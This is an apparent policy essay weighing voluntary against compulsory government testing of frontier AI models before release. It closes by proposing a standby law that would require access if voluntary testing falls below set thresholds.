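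Other proposals give officials power over a model without a clear right to test it. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators negotiating a separate draft considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A secretary who could block a model but not test it would have to rely largely on the developer's own evidence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes Representative Ted Lieu's bill, which would let Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, when it would be too late to test the model before release.

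### The case for staying voluntary

President Trump opposes federal legislation and has praised developers' "tremendous self-policing". He also argued in September that such complex models are hard for outsiders to examine. But voluntary and compulsory tests both need people who understand the models, so this difficulty is a reason to employ better testers rather than a reason to prefer voluntary tests.

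Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the September commitment was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but left questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

The better argument for a voluntary scheme is that it can produce better tests. Congress can require ten days of access to a helpful-only model, but it can't easily require a developer's engineers to explain a puzzling result or suggest where to look next. A company that resents the test might provide only what the law requires. Voluntary terms are also much quicker to change, which matters because advances in a model's abilities can make a test outdated within months.

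However, the present scheme is not purely voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order "voluntary in form" and has "mandatory implications" in its title. Developers who are already under pressure to take part don't have the published rules and rights of appeal that a law could give them.

### The case for a duty

In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding federal standards. In its letter, ARI (2026), the coalition argued that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. It also asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before deployment. Congress could meet most of these demands without giving government testers access to models, so supporters of government testing should ask for that access explicitly.

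Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers. Compulsory access could help change those dynamics, because if every developer must wait for testers, none gains an advantage by refusing. It would also cover developers that have never signed a voluntary agreement and might not sign one even on better terms.

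Compulsory access would probably do little to get more developers to sign, because five already have. It could do more to deepen testers' access, since the forecast chance that they get a useful test of a given flagship model is only about one in three. But compulsion would be a mistake while CAISI lacks the staff and money to test what it already receives, because developers would have to wait for tests that nobody could carry out properly.

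I would therefore have Congress pass a law now that creates a standby duty. The law itself would set out the minimum access, fund the testers, and take effect only if the voluntary scheme failed. This would avoid much of CIRCIA's delay and give developers a reason to keep the delivery and depth of the access they give above the thresholds.

> Every frontier developer must give the agreed access before its next release if, for two years in a row, testers either receive 60% or fewer of flagship models before release or have half of them for less than ten working days. The inspector general, not the testing agency, will decide whether either condition has been met.

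Developers might do just enough to stay above the thresholds. Even then, testers would have access to most flagship models for at least two working weeks, which is longer than anyone can show they get today.
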